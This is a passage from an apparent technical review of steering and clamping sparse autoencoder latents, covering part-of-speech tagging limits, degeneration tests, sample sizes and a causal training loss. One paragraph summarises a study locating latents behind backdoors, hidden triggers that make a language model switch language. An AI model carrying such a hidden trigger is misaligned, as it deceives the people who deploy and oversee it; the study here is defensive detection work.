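Some distinctions are hard for taggers even in well-formed sentences. *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers* (2023), which compares taggers on text from fan wikis, lists notoriously difficult words such as "shattered", which can be an adjective or a past participle, and "willing", which can be an adjective or a present participle. An experimenter who clamps an adjective latent has to count such words correctly, because if the clamp made the model write more participles, the tagger might report more adjectives.

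Ungrammatical text is even harder to tag. For *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (Berzak, Spadine and colleagues, 2016), annotators labeled 5,124 sentences by upper-intermediate learners of English, with an average of 19 words and 2.67 errors per sentence. A tagger trained on standard English correctly labeled about 88% of the words inside those errors. A heavily clamped model can write much worse text than these learners, and taggers are probably less accurate on it.

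In badly broken text, even the right label may be unclear. The annotators generally labelled words as written, so they treated "stuffs" as a plural noun. But in "they do not sale them", they labelled "sale" as a verb, because a correction of the essay showed that the learner had meant "sell". With such rules, they agreed almost as often on the original sentences as on the corrected ones. Word salad from a clamped model comes with no corrected version, so annotators would have no intended meaning to guide them.

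The tagger's mistakes are also likely to be systematic. A word between "the old" and a verb is nearly always a noun in normal English, so a tagger that relies on context may label an adjective there as a noun. Such mistakes would pull the shares towards those of ordinary text and could hide a real effect. An experimenter can estimate the size of this bias by labelling a few hundred words by hand at each clamp value and comparing those labels with the tagger's.

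### Tests for broken text

No parser can definitively determine whether a string is grammatical English, so researchers use a range of simpler tests, each of which misses some kinds of broken text.

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards particular verb tenses and aspects. Their directions came from a statistical method for separating classes, not from an SAE. They counted an output as degenerate if a tagger found no verb in it or if it was too repetitive. The verb test catches fragments, but it also rejects good one-word answers, accepts any word salad that contains a verb, and depends on a tagger that may be wrong.

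The repetition rules use n-grams, which are runs of $n$ words. The repetition rate is usually the share of n-grams that repeat an earlier one. Klerings and colleagues require a rate below 0.25 for single words, 0.3 for pairs and 0.2 for runs of four. They also subtract each of the rates for pairs and runs of three and four from one, multiply the three results, and require the product to be above 0.5.

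The string "the red soup and the red soup and the red soup" has 11 words, 4 of them distinct, so its single-word rate is $1 - 4/11 = 0.64$. It has 10 pairs of adjacent words, also with 4 distinct, so its rate for pairs is 0.6. The string fails both rules. Eleven different words in random order would have a rate of zero for both words and pairs, and would pass both rules.

The appropriate thresholds also depend on the length of the text. Klerings and colleagues applied theirs to single sentences. In longer text, words like "the" and "of" inevitably recur, so the single-word repetition rate rises even if nothing is wrong. In one set of unsteered completions from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) averaged 0.62. That corresponds to a single-word repetition rate of 0.38, so a typical completion would have failed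 the single-sentence rule.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen avoid this problem by dividing the type-token ratio of the steered text by that of unsteered text on the same prompts. A value of 1 means that the steered text is as varied as the unsteered text. This measure still doesn't detect word salad, which can be very varied. In one of their conditions the value was 0.95, even though a detector for loops and very short outputs flagged 30.6% of the completions.

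Likelihood is a more general test. The experimenter removes the steering, feeds the finished text back into the model, and computes the average surprise per token:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens in the completion. The probabilities are also conditioned on the prompt. Perplexity, the other common measure, is the exponential of this number. Both are low when the unsteered model assigns high probability to the tokens.

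Likelihood can catch damage that repetition rules miss. In one condition, Qwen wrote recipes and instructions full of invented product codes. The loop detector flagged only 4.2% of the completions, but the average surprise rose from 0.32 to 1.41. However, repetitive text is very predictable, so broken text can score well on likelihood. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a latent that made Qwen repeat the same few words, separated by commas. The type-token ratio fell to 0.09, yet the surprise was only 0.41, compared with 0.33 for unsteered text and well below their preset limit of twice the unsteered value. Another latent made the model switch to a contemplative tone, and the surprise was 6.8 times the baseline, even though some of the text was fluent prose.

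Likelihood under the unsteered model is a poor test of grammaticality. If clamping a latent doubled the share of adjectives and every sentence stayed grammatical, the text would still be less likely under that model. A lower score could therefore come from the effect that the experimenter is looking for, the damage that they want to rule out, or both.

An acceptability classifier, a model trained on sentences that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, measures grammaticality more directly. The mistakes in its training sentences are usually the kinds that linguists or learners make, so it may not work on a clamped model's output. It also judges one sentence at a time, so it would accept a grammatical sentence repeated twenty times.

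Minimal pairs test a model's grammar without generated text, so they need no tagger or random sampling. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The experimenter checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. BLiMP, which Klerings and colleagues cite as a test of grammatical knowledge, is a large English benchmark of this type. Running it with and without a clamp would show whether the clamp disturbs particular rules of grammar. But a clamped model could give the grammatical sentence a higher probability in every pair and still repeat the same text in a loop when generating.

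Researchers can also ask another language model to judge the text. Klerings and colleagues suggest narrowing down the settings with cheaper measures first and saving this one for the final evaluation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used automated judges on ten sets of steered completions that had passed an improved version of their detector. Judges that were not told which texts were steered described the steered ones as looping or repetitive in eight of the ten cases. Two further judges per case all concluded that the text was degenerate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they were instructed to reject each case by default.

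Text can also pass every test of fluency and still have changed in unintended ways. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the present tense, a sentence about a sunset over the ocean became one about a 25-year-old vegetarian. Their main measures didn't detect the change of topic, so they added BERTScore, which uses a separate language model to compare the meaning of two texts. The similarity between steered and unsteered output averaged 0.56 when the model could write any sentence and 0.77 when it had to change the tense or aspect of a given sentence.

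Topic shifts can change part-of-speech counts because different kinds of text use different proportions of nouns, verbs and adjectives. If a clamp makes a model write product descriptions instead of dialogue, the share of adjectives may well rise, even if the latent is unrelated to adjectives. Having the model rewrite given sentences reduces this risk but also limits how much the clamp can affect the output.

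### An audit of a standard detector

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested how much damage a typical detector misses. The detector flags a completion that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. The soup example above would pass because no word in it appears twice in a row.

They applied it to Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct while steering with a latent labeled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements such as "I don't have feelings". At each steering strength, they drew 12 completions for each of eight prompts about the model's identity, for a total of 96. They also counted the lexically intact completions, which they defined as those with a type-token ratio of at least 0.60 and no repeated run of five words.

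| Steering strength | Flagged by the detector | Word variety relative to unsteered text | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 (unsteered) | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

At +500, the detector flagged no completions, even though only 12 of 96 were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, and the text had less than half its usual variety. Most of the other 84 were grammatical but kept reusing the same phrases. The detector also wrongly rated −1000 as worse than +1000. It flagged five times as many completions at −1000, but the text at +1000 was far more repetitive and none of the completions there were intact.

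Steering does not always produce such low scores. On Google's Gemma-2-2B-it, steering a comparable latent at a strength of −200 changed the model's style, but word variety stayed at 0.98 of normal and 88.9% of the completions were intact.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the thresholds for "intact" by looking at the text and did not calibrate them against human ratings. The thresholds are too strict for recipes and instructions, where lists naturally repeat phrases. With a different latent at +500, only 15.6% of completions on such prompts counted as intact, even though word variety was 0.92 of normal. The drop from 89 to 12 is more trustworthy because both figures come from the same prompts and relative word variety also fell.

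Researchers using only a loop detector would have reported the text at +500 as fully coherent. "0% degeneration" therefore means only that the detector's rules flagged none of the text, and readers also need a measure of variety or a sample of the text to judge coherence.

### How many sentences a comparison needs

Suppose that 99% of sentences are grammatical in the reconstructed run and 97% are grammatical with a clamp. Whether this is a real fall or chance depends on the number of sentences. The Wilson interval, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use for their main comparisons, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ sentences is grammatical, the 95% interval is

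$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right), \qquad z = 1.96$$

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, works badly for shares near 0% or 100%. For 99 grammatical sentences out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 101%. The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%.

| Sentences per condition | Interval around 99% | Interval around 97% |
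|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 500 | 97.7% to 99.6% | 95.1% to 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.2% to 99.5% | 95.7% to 97.9% |

With 100 sentences per condition, the intervals overlap almost entirely, and the fall could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, they no longer overlap, but requiring separate intervals is stricter than necessary. At 500 sentences they still overlap slightly, yet an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points, which excludes zero. An experimenter needs about 760 sentences per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of this size at the 5% significance level.

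Detecting large effects takes far fewer completions. The Wilson intervals for the audit's 12 and 89 intact completions out of 96 are 7% to 21% and 86% to 96%, respectively. The detector flagged 0 of 96 completions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.8%, even for the kinds of failure it can detect.

Menon and colleagues do not state how many sentences they generated at each clamp value, so we can't tell how small an effect their experiment could have detected.

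These calculations assume that the sentences are independent. In the toy language they are, since each one starts afresh from the same token. Completions of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 12 completions from each of eight prompts contain less information than one completion from each of 96 prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen allow for this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of prompts from the original ones, with replacement, and recomputes the result. For one rate of 87.5%, the Wilson interval is 79.4% to 92.7% and the bootstrap interval is 77.1% to 96.9%. Words in the same sentence also depend on each other, so a bootstrap of part-of-speech shares should draw whole sentences, not single words.

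Testing many shares at once also produces false positives. With eleven clamp values and six parts of speech, there are 66 shares to compare with the unclamped run. At the 5% level, about three of them would look significant even if the latent had no effect. Two safeguards are to state in advance which shares should rise or fall, as Menon and colleagues do for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and to check whether a change grows steadily with the clamp value.

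## When clamping a part-of-speech latent changes nothing

Menon and colleagues clamped the adjective latent at eleven values from $-v_{\max}$ to $v_{\max}$, and the text did not visibly change at any of them. In their plots, the shares of all six parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences stay essentially flat across the range. Nouns did not become more common at high values, although they should have if the second block used the latent. Clamping latents for other parts of speech had no effect either.

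The results come as plots without the underlying numbers, so a change of a percentage point or so could be there without being visible.

### The counter latent in Expr

The test in Expr, the language of arithmetic expressions, is easier to score because the right answer is a number. Menon and colleagues gave the model the start of an expression and clamped the latent that is active when exactly one more expression is needed. Then they counted how many expressions the model added.

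| Start of the sequence | Expressions missing | Written at $-v_{\max}$ | Written at 0 | Written at $v_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| un tern 8 bin tern bin bin 6 7 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| bin un tern bin 0 7 0 bin 3 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| un tern 9 7 un tern un bin 6 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| tern 1 7 tern tern 7 tern tern un un | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the sequence with one expression missing, the latent is normally active on the last symbol. Clamping it to 0 removes that signal, but the model still wrote one expression and stopped. In the other three sequences, the latent is normally inactive at the end. Clamping it to $v_{\max}$ falsely signals that one expression remains, but the model still wrote all the missing expressions.

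Four sequences is a small sample, but clamping a latent that controlled when the model stops would have caused an error in most of them. Damage from the SAE's reconstruction is unlikely to explain the result, since unclamped reconstructions from this type of SAE almost always gave valid output in Expr.

### What the flat lines imply

Menon and colleagues conclude that the counter latent is only correlational. A latent can match an input category almost perfectly without the model using it.

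The paper is less consistent about how common such latents are. The abstract says that latents do not always affect the computation, the introduction says they rarely do, and an appendix says that most features have no effect. The experiments with ordinary SAEs cover one counter latent and a few part-of-speech latents, picked because they had clear explanations. This sample supports the abstract's claim but is too small to support the other two.

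The model must still use parts of speech, since it could hardly write grammatical sentences more than 99% of the time otherwise. With the adjective latent clamped to zero, its sentences were still grammatical, so it was still putting nouns after adjectives. The SAE's reconstruction replaces the whole residual stream between the two blocks, so the second block has no other source of information about the current word. The decoder bias is the same for every word and can't identify an adjective. Other latents must therefore carry enough information to do so, at least to the precision of the plot. Menon and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their set-up.

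This explains why removing the adjective latent does nothing, but not why holding it at $v_{\max}$ on nouns, verbs and conjunctions also does nothing. The explanations below for the second result are inferences, because Menon and colleagues did not test them on these SAEs.

### How many latents carry the information

The adjective latent's SAE can have up to 128 latents active at once, which is also the number of dimensions in the activation. If all 128 were active with equal values, and their directions had equal length and were at right angles to each other, removing one would shorten their sum by about 0.4%. Real latents contribute unequally, and the adjective latent could be one of the largest, but many other active latents could still duplicate the information it carries.

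Density can't be the whole explanation, though. Clamping the Expr latent also had no effect, and that latent comes from an SAE with at most 16 active latents, where removing one of 16 equal latents would shorten the sum by about 3%.

An experimenter could find out how widely the information is spread by ablating larger and larger sets of latents until the model stops writing nouns after adjectives. Menon and colleagues report clamping groups of latents only for SAEs trained with a modified loss.

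*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) has a good design for studying this. It trained a probe, a linear classifier, on a model's activations, then removed the probe's direction from the residual stream. This flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the test statements. The study then removed sets of 16 of the SAE's 16,384 latents. Removing latents that were both aligned with the probe and gradient-sensitive, meaning that small changes in them had a large estimated effect on the output, flipped 12.1%. Removing the 16 latents best aligned with the probe flipped only 6.8%, and removing random latents flipped 0.7%. For the toy grammar, one would train a probe for adjectives, remove its direction, and count how many latents must be removed to have the same effect. The results also suggest that choosing latents by how well they match a category, as Menon and colleagues did, can miss those that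 most affect the model's behaviour.

Clamping one latent may change nothing because part-of-speech information isn't concentrated in any small set of latents. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) ablated SAE latents in a model that solves Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles. This did more damage than removing probe directions, but the highest-ranked latents mattered no more than random subsets. The SAE had captured information the model needed, but that information wasn't concentrated in the latents that looked most relevant.

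### Whether the second block reads the direction

The simplest explanation for both parts of the result is that the second block barely responds to the latent's decoder direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found in four models that later computation is sensitive to only a small subset of directions, and that this subset changes with the context. It also found that interventions mostly promote outputs that the context already supports.

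In the toy grammar, context could hide a real effect of clamping. A noun can't legally follow a subject noun, so suppose the model gives nouns a total probability of 0.01% there. If the clamp raised the score of every noun by 3, the odds of a noun would rise by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$, but the probability would still be only about 0.2%, so hardly any sampled sentences would show the effect.

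But nouns are grammatical after a verb. If they have a 20% probability there, the same change in score would raise it to 83%, and the share of nouns in the text would rise sharply. The flat lines therefore suggest that the clamp barely changes the noun scores, even where a noun would be grammatical.

The direct test is to look at the scores themselves and skip the sampling. Leaving out normalisation, the second block computes

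$$L_1(x) = x + \mathrm{attn}(x) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x + \mathrm{attn}(x)\big)$$

so a shift in $x$ can reach the output directly, through attention or through the MLP. Menon and colleagues separated these paths for an adjective latent from an SAE trained with their modified loss. Doing the same for the ordinary latent, next to random directions of equal length, would settle the matter. If the scores moved no more than under a random shift on any path, the second block would not be reading the direction.

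Two 2026 studies found latents of this kind elsewhere. One, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, examined a physics model with an output module that estimates a particle's direction. Zeroing a latent for a recognisable concept raised the angular error by 0.034°, while removing unrelated latents that fire equally often raised it by 0.024°. The same control would be useful for the adjective latent. The study stresses that a latent can be irrelevant to one output module and still matter to another. Menon and colleagues' model has only one output, the next word, so the adjective latent has no other output to affect.

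The other, *LLM Forensics* (2026), searched for latents behind backdoors, hidden triggers that make a language model switch to another language. It calls a latent a detector if it reliably distinguishes triggered from untriggered text. A latent counts as a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the language switch or steering with it causes the switch on new prompts without the trigger. By that standard, the adjective latent is a detector but not a handle. The best detectors and the best handles were sometimes in different layers. In one model, layer 8 had latents that picked out the trigger well, while layer 12 had weaker detectors but stronger effects from ablation.

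### Whether the latent covers the whole category

An adjective latent might track only some adjectives, while other latents cover the rest. This can happen through feature absorption, which the LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* discusses. In feature absorption, a latent for a specific case also takes over the general feature. For example, the direction of a latent for the word "old" might include the general adjective signal, so the adjective latent would not activate on "old". The post proposes ablating a latent in one SAE and checking which latents change in a second SAE. If ablating the "old" latent weakened the second SAE's adjective latent, that would be a sign of absorption. The test fails if both SAEs have absorbed the feature in the same way.

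The adjective latent's correlation of 0.985 nearly rules out that it misses an adjective. If the ten adjectives were equally frequent and the latent missed one but responded equally to the other nine, its correlation with the category could be at most $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, however common adjectives are. The correlations for the verb and adverb latents are also above that limit. Only the conjunction latent, at 0.932, could have missed a word.

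A latent can respond to every adjective and still cover only part of what distinguishes adjectives inside the model. *Projecting Assumptions* provides some evidence for this. In its model of the same grammar, the clusters for the parts of speech are visible in three dimensions, but each cluster spreads over several dimensions, and the number needed to capture 99% of the variance differs between parts of speech. Top-k SAEs therefore needed a different $k$ to reconstruct each category well. Some latents for different parts of speech also tended to be active together in three of the study's four types of SAE, all except its own design, SpaDE.

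*Projecting Assumptions* reports no clamping on this grammar, so the effect described here is an inference. Clamping the adjective latent on a noun leaves the noun's own latents in place, so the activation may fall outside both the noun and adjective clusters, and the second block may still treat the word as a noun.

Swapping latents would test this. The experimenter replaces all 1,024 of a noun's latent values with those of an adjective. The second block then receives the same vector it would if the current word were that adjective, so the model should write a noun next. By swapping fewer and fewer latents, the experimenter can find the smallest set that still has this effect. If swapping one latent is not enough but swapping ten is, the null result came from changing only one latent.

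### The range of clamp values

The largest clamp value in the formal-language grid is a tenth of the Golden Gate setting. It would be easy to test whether larger values change the toy model's text.

However, the latent never exceeds $v_{\max}$ on ordinary text, so an effect that appears only at $10\,v_{\max}$ would show that the direction can change the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. The choice of range also doesn't affect the clamp to zero, which removes the latent's entire contribution.

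Some evidence also suggests that the range is wide enough for this model. With the modified loss, Menon and colleagues found adjective latents that change the text when clamped between $-v_{\max}$ and $v_{\max}$. This comparison isn't conclusive, because $v_{\max}$ can produce a longer shift in one SAE than in another. A fair comparison would plot each latent's effect against the length of the shift, with shifts of the same lengths in random directions as a control.

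### The same shift at every position

Menon and colleagues clamped the latent at every token, and part of such a shift cancels in the attention module. Attention decides how much position $t$ takes from position $s$ by multiplying a query vector $Qx_t$ with a key vector $Kx_s$, then applying a softmax over all $s$. If every activation shifts by the same vector $\delta$, the product becomes

$$Q(x_t + \delta)\cdot K(x_s + \delta) = Qx_t \cdot Kx_s + Q\delta \cdot Kx_s + Q(x_t + \delta)\cdot K\delta$$

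The last term is the same for every $s$, so it cancels in the softmax, whose output does not change when the same amount is added to all its inputs. The middle term remains, so attention can still change, but less than it might if only one position had shifted. In the real model, the cancellation is only approximate because the activations are normalised before attention and the shift is smaller wherever the latent is already active.

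Cancellation is a weak explanation for the adjective latent. The MLP processes each position separately, so nothing cancels there, and the current word alone determines that a noun comes next. Cancellation could matter more in Expr, where Menon and colleagues expect the model to rely mostly on attention. Clamping the latent only at the last token and measuring the next-word probabilities would show whether cancellation explains the result in each language.

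The closest existing comparison is a study of an image classifier, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which suppressed latents either at the one image location where they were most active or at all locations. Suppressing a latent at one location had almost no effect, while suppressing it everywhere had a small effect that never changed the predicted class. The effects added up across locations in that case, but the study never raised latents.

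### City facts in GPT-2 small

To support their result, Menon and colleagues cite a study of natural text, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024). Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether SAE latents separate OpenAI's GPT-2 Small's knowledge of a city's country from its knowledge of the city's continent.

The experiment copied latent values from one prompt to another instead of clamping them to a fixed value. If a set of latents encodes a city's country, copying its values from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Paris is in Europe. For each SAE, an optimiser learned which latents to copy, using 40 cities and 3,200 pairs of prompts.

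Chaudhary and Geiger compared four public SAEs with the model's raw neurons and with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns directions specifically for this task from examples of the desired answers, so its score is a ceiling. These are the results at layer 1 for changing the country and keeping the continent:

| What they copied | Country changed (%) | Continent kept (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
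| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with downstream loss | 86 | 33 | 59 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons, and no SAE came near DAS. At layer 5, the OpenAI SAE scored 70, compared with 73 for neurons and 94 for DAS.

Menon and colleagues describe these results as qualitatively similar to theirs, but their latents changed nothing in the toy grammar, while the SAE latents in GPT-2 did change the model's answers. For three of the four SAEs, the GPT-2 latents changed the country in at least 84% of cases. They failed because they usually changed the continent as well. Both studies conclude that an SAE doesn't necessarily split activations into the parts that the model uses separately.

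The DAS score shows that the two facts were separable in GPT-2, so the SAEs caused the shortfall. On the toy grammar, DAS could also find the directions that the second block uses to recognise an adjective. Comparing these with the adjective latent's decoder direction would show how much the SAE missed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied the same selection method to Google's Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with about 65,000 latents. The method selected 2,828 latents for the country a city is in when applied to a top-k SAE, and 12,900 when applied to a ReLU SAE. Even a simple fact can involve thousands of latents, so it is less surprising that clamping one has no visible effect.

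Hoang and colleagues then removed single latents in many contexts and measured how the next-token scores changed relative to the unclamped reconstruction. Few latents changed the scores in the same direction every time. The effects of latents for facts, such as a city's country, often had some structure but usually spanned several directions. Latents for operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt mostly had scattered effects, as expected when the right word differs between prompts.

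A latent can therefore have an effect in every context but show none on average. This is unlikely for the adjective latent, because a noun usually follows an adjective. It is more plausible for a noun latent, whose effect should depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object. Recording the change in scores separately for subjects and objects would reveal such an effect.

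## Training latents that change the output when clamped

The adjective latent shows that an SAE latent can represent a category accurately without affecting the output. Menon and colleagues concluded that SAE training should aim for causal effects directly, and they added a loss term that depends on how the rest of the model uses the latents.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes between regressing a model's output on a latent's activation and taking the model's gradient with respect to that activation. The regression predicts how much the output should change when the latent changes, while the gradient gives a first estimate of how much the output will change if an experimenter edits the activation. The regression can predict a large change for a latent even when the gradient estimate is close to zero.

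### The causal loss

Write $g$ for everything after the encoder: the decoder, the second block and the matrix that produces the output scores. Given a latent vector $z$, $g(z)$ is a list of scores with one entry per vocabulary item. For every training sequence, the new term requires these steps:

1. Compute the latent vector of each token.
2. Pair each token with the token in the same sequence whose latent vector is nearest. Call the two vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$.
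3. Draw a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and mix the vectors into $\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2$.
4. Run the rest of the model on the mixture.
5. Penalise the squared difference between the result and the same mixture of the two separate outputs.

As a formula, with MSE for the mean squared difference,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(g\big(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2\big),\; \lambda\, g(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(z_2)\Big)$$

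and the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights, and this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with steering strength.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has two words. The scores are $g(z_1) = (4, 0)$ at one token and $g(z_2) = (0, 2)$ at its neighbour, and $\lambda$ is 0.75. The target is $0.75 \times (4, 0) + 0.25 \times (0, 2) = (3, 0.5)$. If the model outputs $(2.6, 0.7)$ when it runs on the mixed latents, the differences from the target are $-0.4$ and $0.2$, so the loss is $(0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10$. If $g$ were linear, the output would be $(3, 0.5)$ and the loss would be zero.

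Menon and colleagues adapted this idea from research on video, where neighbouring frames share most of their content, which helps a model learn what varies independently. They treat words in the same sentence as similarly related. They chose the nearest neighbour to keep the change to each latent vector small, and they draw a new $\lambda$ at every training step so that the loss covers changes of many sizes.

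They did not simply reward latents for changing the output a lot when ablated, because arbitrary changes would work against separating the latents into meaningful parts. The term they used instead rewards effects for being close to linear, but it does not penalise a latent for having no effect. For example, if a latent is 5 in $z_1$ and 0 in $z_2$, and the second block ignores its decoder direction, the latent changes neither side of the comparison and adds nothing to the loss.

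The pairing may weaken the term further. An adjective's nearest neighbour is probably another adjective if the sentence has one. Both predict a noun, so the pair contains little information about what distinguishes adjectives from other words. Training the same SAE with several values of $\beta$, including zero, would show how much the causal term contributes to the results below.

### What clamping the new latents did

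With the causal loss, Menon and colleagues again found latents that correlate with adjectives, verbs and adverbs. This time, clamping them in the same way as before changed the text. Clamping a single adjective latent changed the share of each part of speech as they had predicted, with more nouns when it was clamped to high values.

The new SAEs had several latents for each category, so they also clamped groups of them:

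| Category | Latents found | Group sizes clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 15 | 15, 8, 4, 2 |
| Verbs | 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Adverbs | 13 | 13, 7, 4, 2 |

They picked the smaller groups at random and report clear and predictable effects for all three categories. Clamping the verb latents made verbs rarer, and clamping the adverb latents made conjunctions and adverbs more common. Because random groups worked, it is less likely that one exceptional latent in each category was responsible. However, they plot only one group of each size, so it is unclear how much the effect varies with the choice of latents.

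As with the null result, the evidence consists of plots without numbers, and there is no control with random directions. The match with the predictions partly makes up for this, because a push in a random direction could easily disturb the shares but would be unlikely to produce the predicted pattern for three different categories.

### Why the sentences stop being grammatical

The plots also show a cost. As soon as the part-of-speech shares move clearly away from normal, the share of grammatical sentences drops sharply.

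The way the clamp works could explain this by itself. A strong adjective signal makes a noun more likely next, and the experimenter holds that signal high at every token, including tokens after which the grammar forbids a noun. The table shows what would happen if the clamped latent completely determined the next word:

| Last word | Adjective latent: next word legal? | Verb latent: next word legal? | Adverb latent: next word legal? |
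|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of sentence) | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| Noun in the subject | Never | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Adjective | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| Verb | Always | Always | Always |
| Noun in the object | Never | Sometimes | Always |
| Adverb | Never | Sometimes | Always |

Clamping the adjective latent would cause an error at the second word. Clamping an adverb latent would cause one at the first, because the model would start with a conjunction or an adverb, or end the sentence before producing a word, and the grammar allows none of these.

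A much weaker clamp can also make many sentences ungrammatical. For example, the eight-word sentence "old dogs chase cats and young birds quickly" has three nouns. If the clamp adds a 10% chance of an extra noun after every noun and changes nothing else, the share of nouns over many such sentences rises from 37.5% to just about 40%, but only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the sentences remain grammatical.

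The grammar allows more nouns than the model usually writes. A legal sentence can be up to two-thirds nouns, as in "Dogs chase cats". A model could write many more nouns than usual by using them in place of pronouns and giving more verbs an object. Changing the shares therefore didn't have to make the output less grammatical, at least up to that limit.

Menon and colleagues explain the fall differently. They cite earlier work on images, which found that networks have trouble learning separate representations for factors that are correlated in the training data. In their view, part-of-speech shares and grammaticality are two such factors, so a latent that changes one also changes the other. They add that interventions on large models often make the text less coherent too, which suggests a more general problem.

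This explanation seems weaker for the toy grammar. Every training sentence is grammatical, so grammaticality never varies in the data and can't correlate with anything. Grammaticality also depends on the order of all the words in a sentence, and it isn't obvious what a separate latent for it would look like at a single token.

An experimenter could test the two explanations by clamping the adjective latent only where a noun may legally follow:

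1. Generate text without a clamp until the last word is a verb.
2. Clamp the adjective latent at that verb and draw the next word.
3. Remove the clamp, recompute the activations for the whole sentence, and continue until the next verb.

The third step matters because earlier activations can affect later words through attention. If the clamp stayed in place, the second block might no longer detect that the sentence already has a verb and output a second one after the object, which would be a grammatical error with a different cause.

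If the errors come from promoting nouns where grammar doesn't allow them, this limited clamp should raise the share of nouns and leave grammaticality unchanged from the unclamped reconstructed run. If the latent combines part of speech with something else the model needs for grammar, grammaticality should fall here too. Clamping only after nouns would be a useful second run, because it should greatly reduce grammaticality if the first explanation is right.

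Another possible cause is that a clamped activation is unlike anything the second block normally receives. For example, a strong adjective signal in a verb's activation is unnatural, even though a noun may follow the verb. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others activate normally inactive pathways. The experimenter could estimate this damage by repeating the limited clamp with random shifts of the same length.

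### Why only three parts of speech

The causal loss produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the loss favoring linear effects. The loss is zero for every $\lambda$ only if the output changes in a straight line as the latents move from $z_1$ to $z_2$. The whole model can't be linear, but the SAE can learn decoder directions that affect its more linear parts.

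They argue that the MLP is more linear than attention. An MLP applies a matrix, a function called GELU, and another matrix. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero, so the MLP is nearly linear as long as each input to GELU stays large and keeps the same sign. Attention multiplies activations by each other and passes the products through a softmax. A decoder direction that works through the MLP should therefore have a lower causal loss than one that works through attention.

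The three categories fit this account because they are the ones whose permitted next words don't depend on position. The second block can compute those next words from the current word, without attention. After a noun, pronoun or conjunction, it has to attend to earlier words.

Menon and colleagues also found no interpretable latents when they used the causal loss on Dyck-2 and Expr. They expect this because the models rely mostly on attention for those languages. Both results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that the causal loss makes interpretable latents harder to find in general.

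Latents for nouns and pronouns may also be missing because exactly the same words can follow either one in this grammar, so a loss based on outputs does not reward an SAE for separating them. This wouldn't explain the missing latents for conjunctions, and one might still expect a single latent covering both nouns and pronouns.

The direct path to the output scores, which skips both modules, is also a problem for this account. It is more linear than the MLP, so a strong preference for linearity should favour it. One answer is that the SAE must still reconstruct the model's activations. If the model stores "this is an adjective" after the first block and uses the second block's MLP to turn it into higher noun scores, an accurate SAE can't bypass that step.

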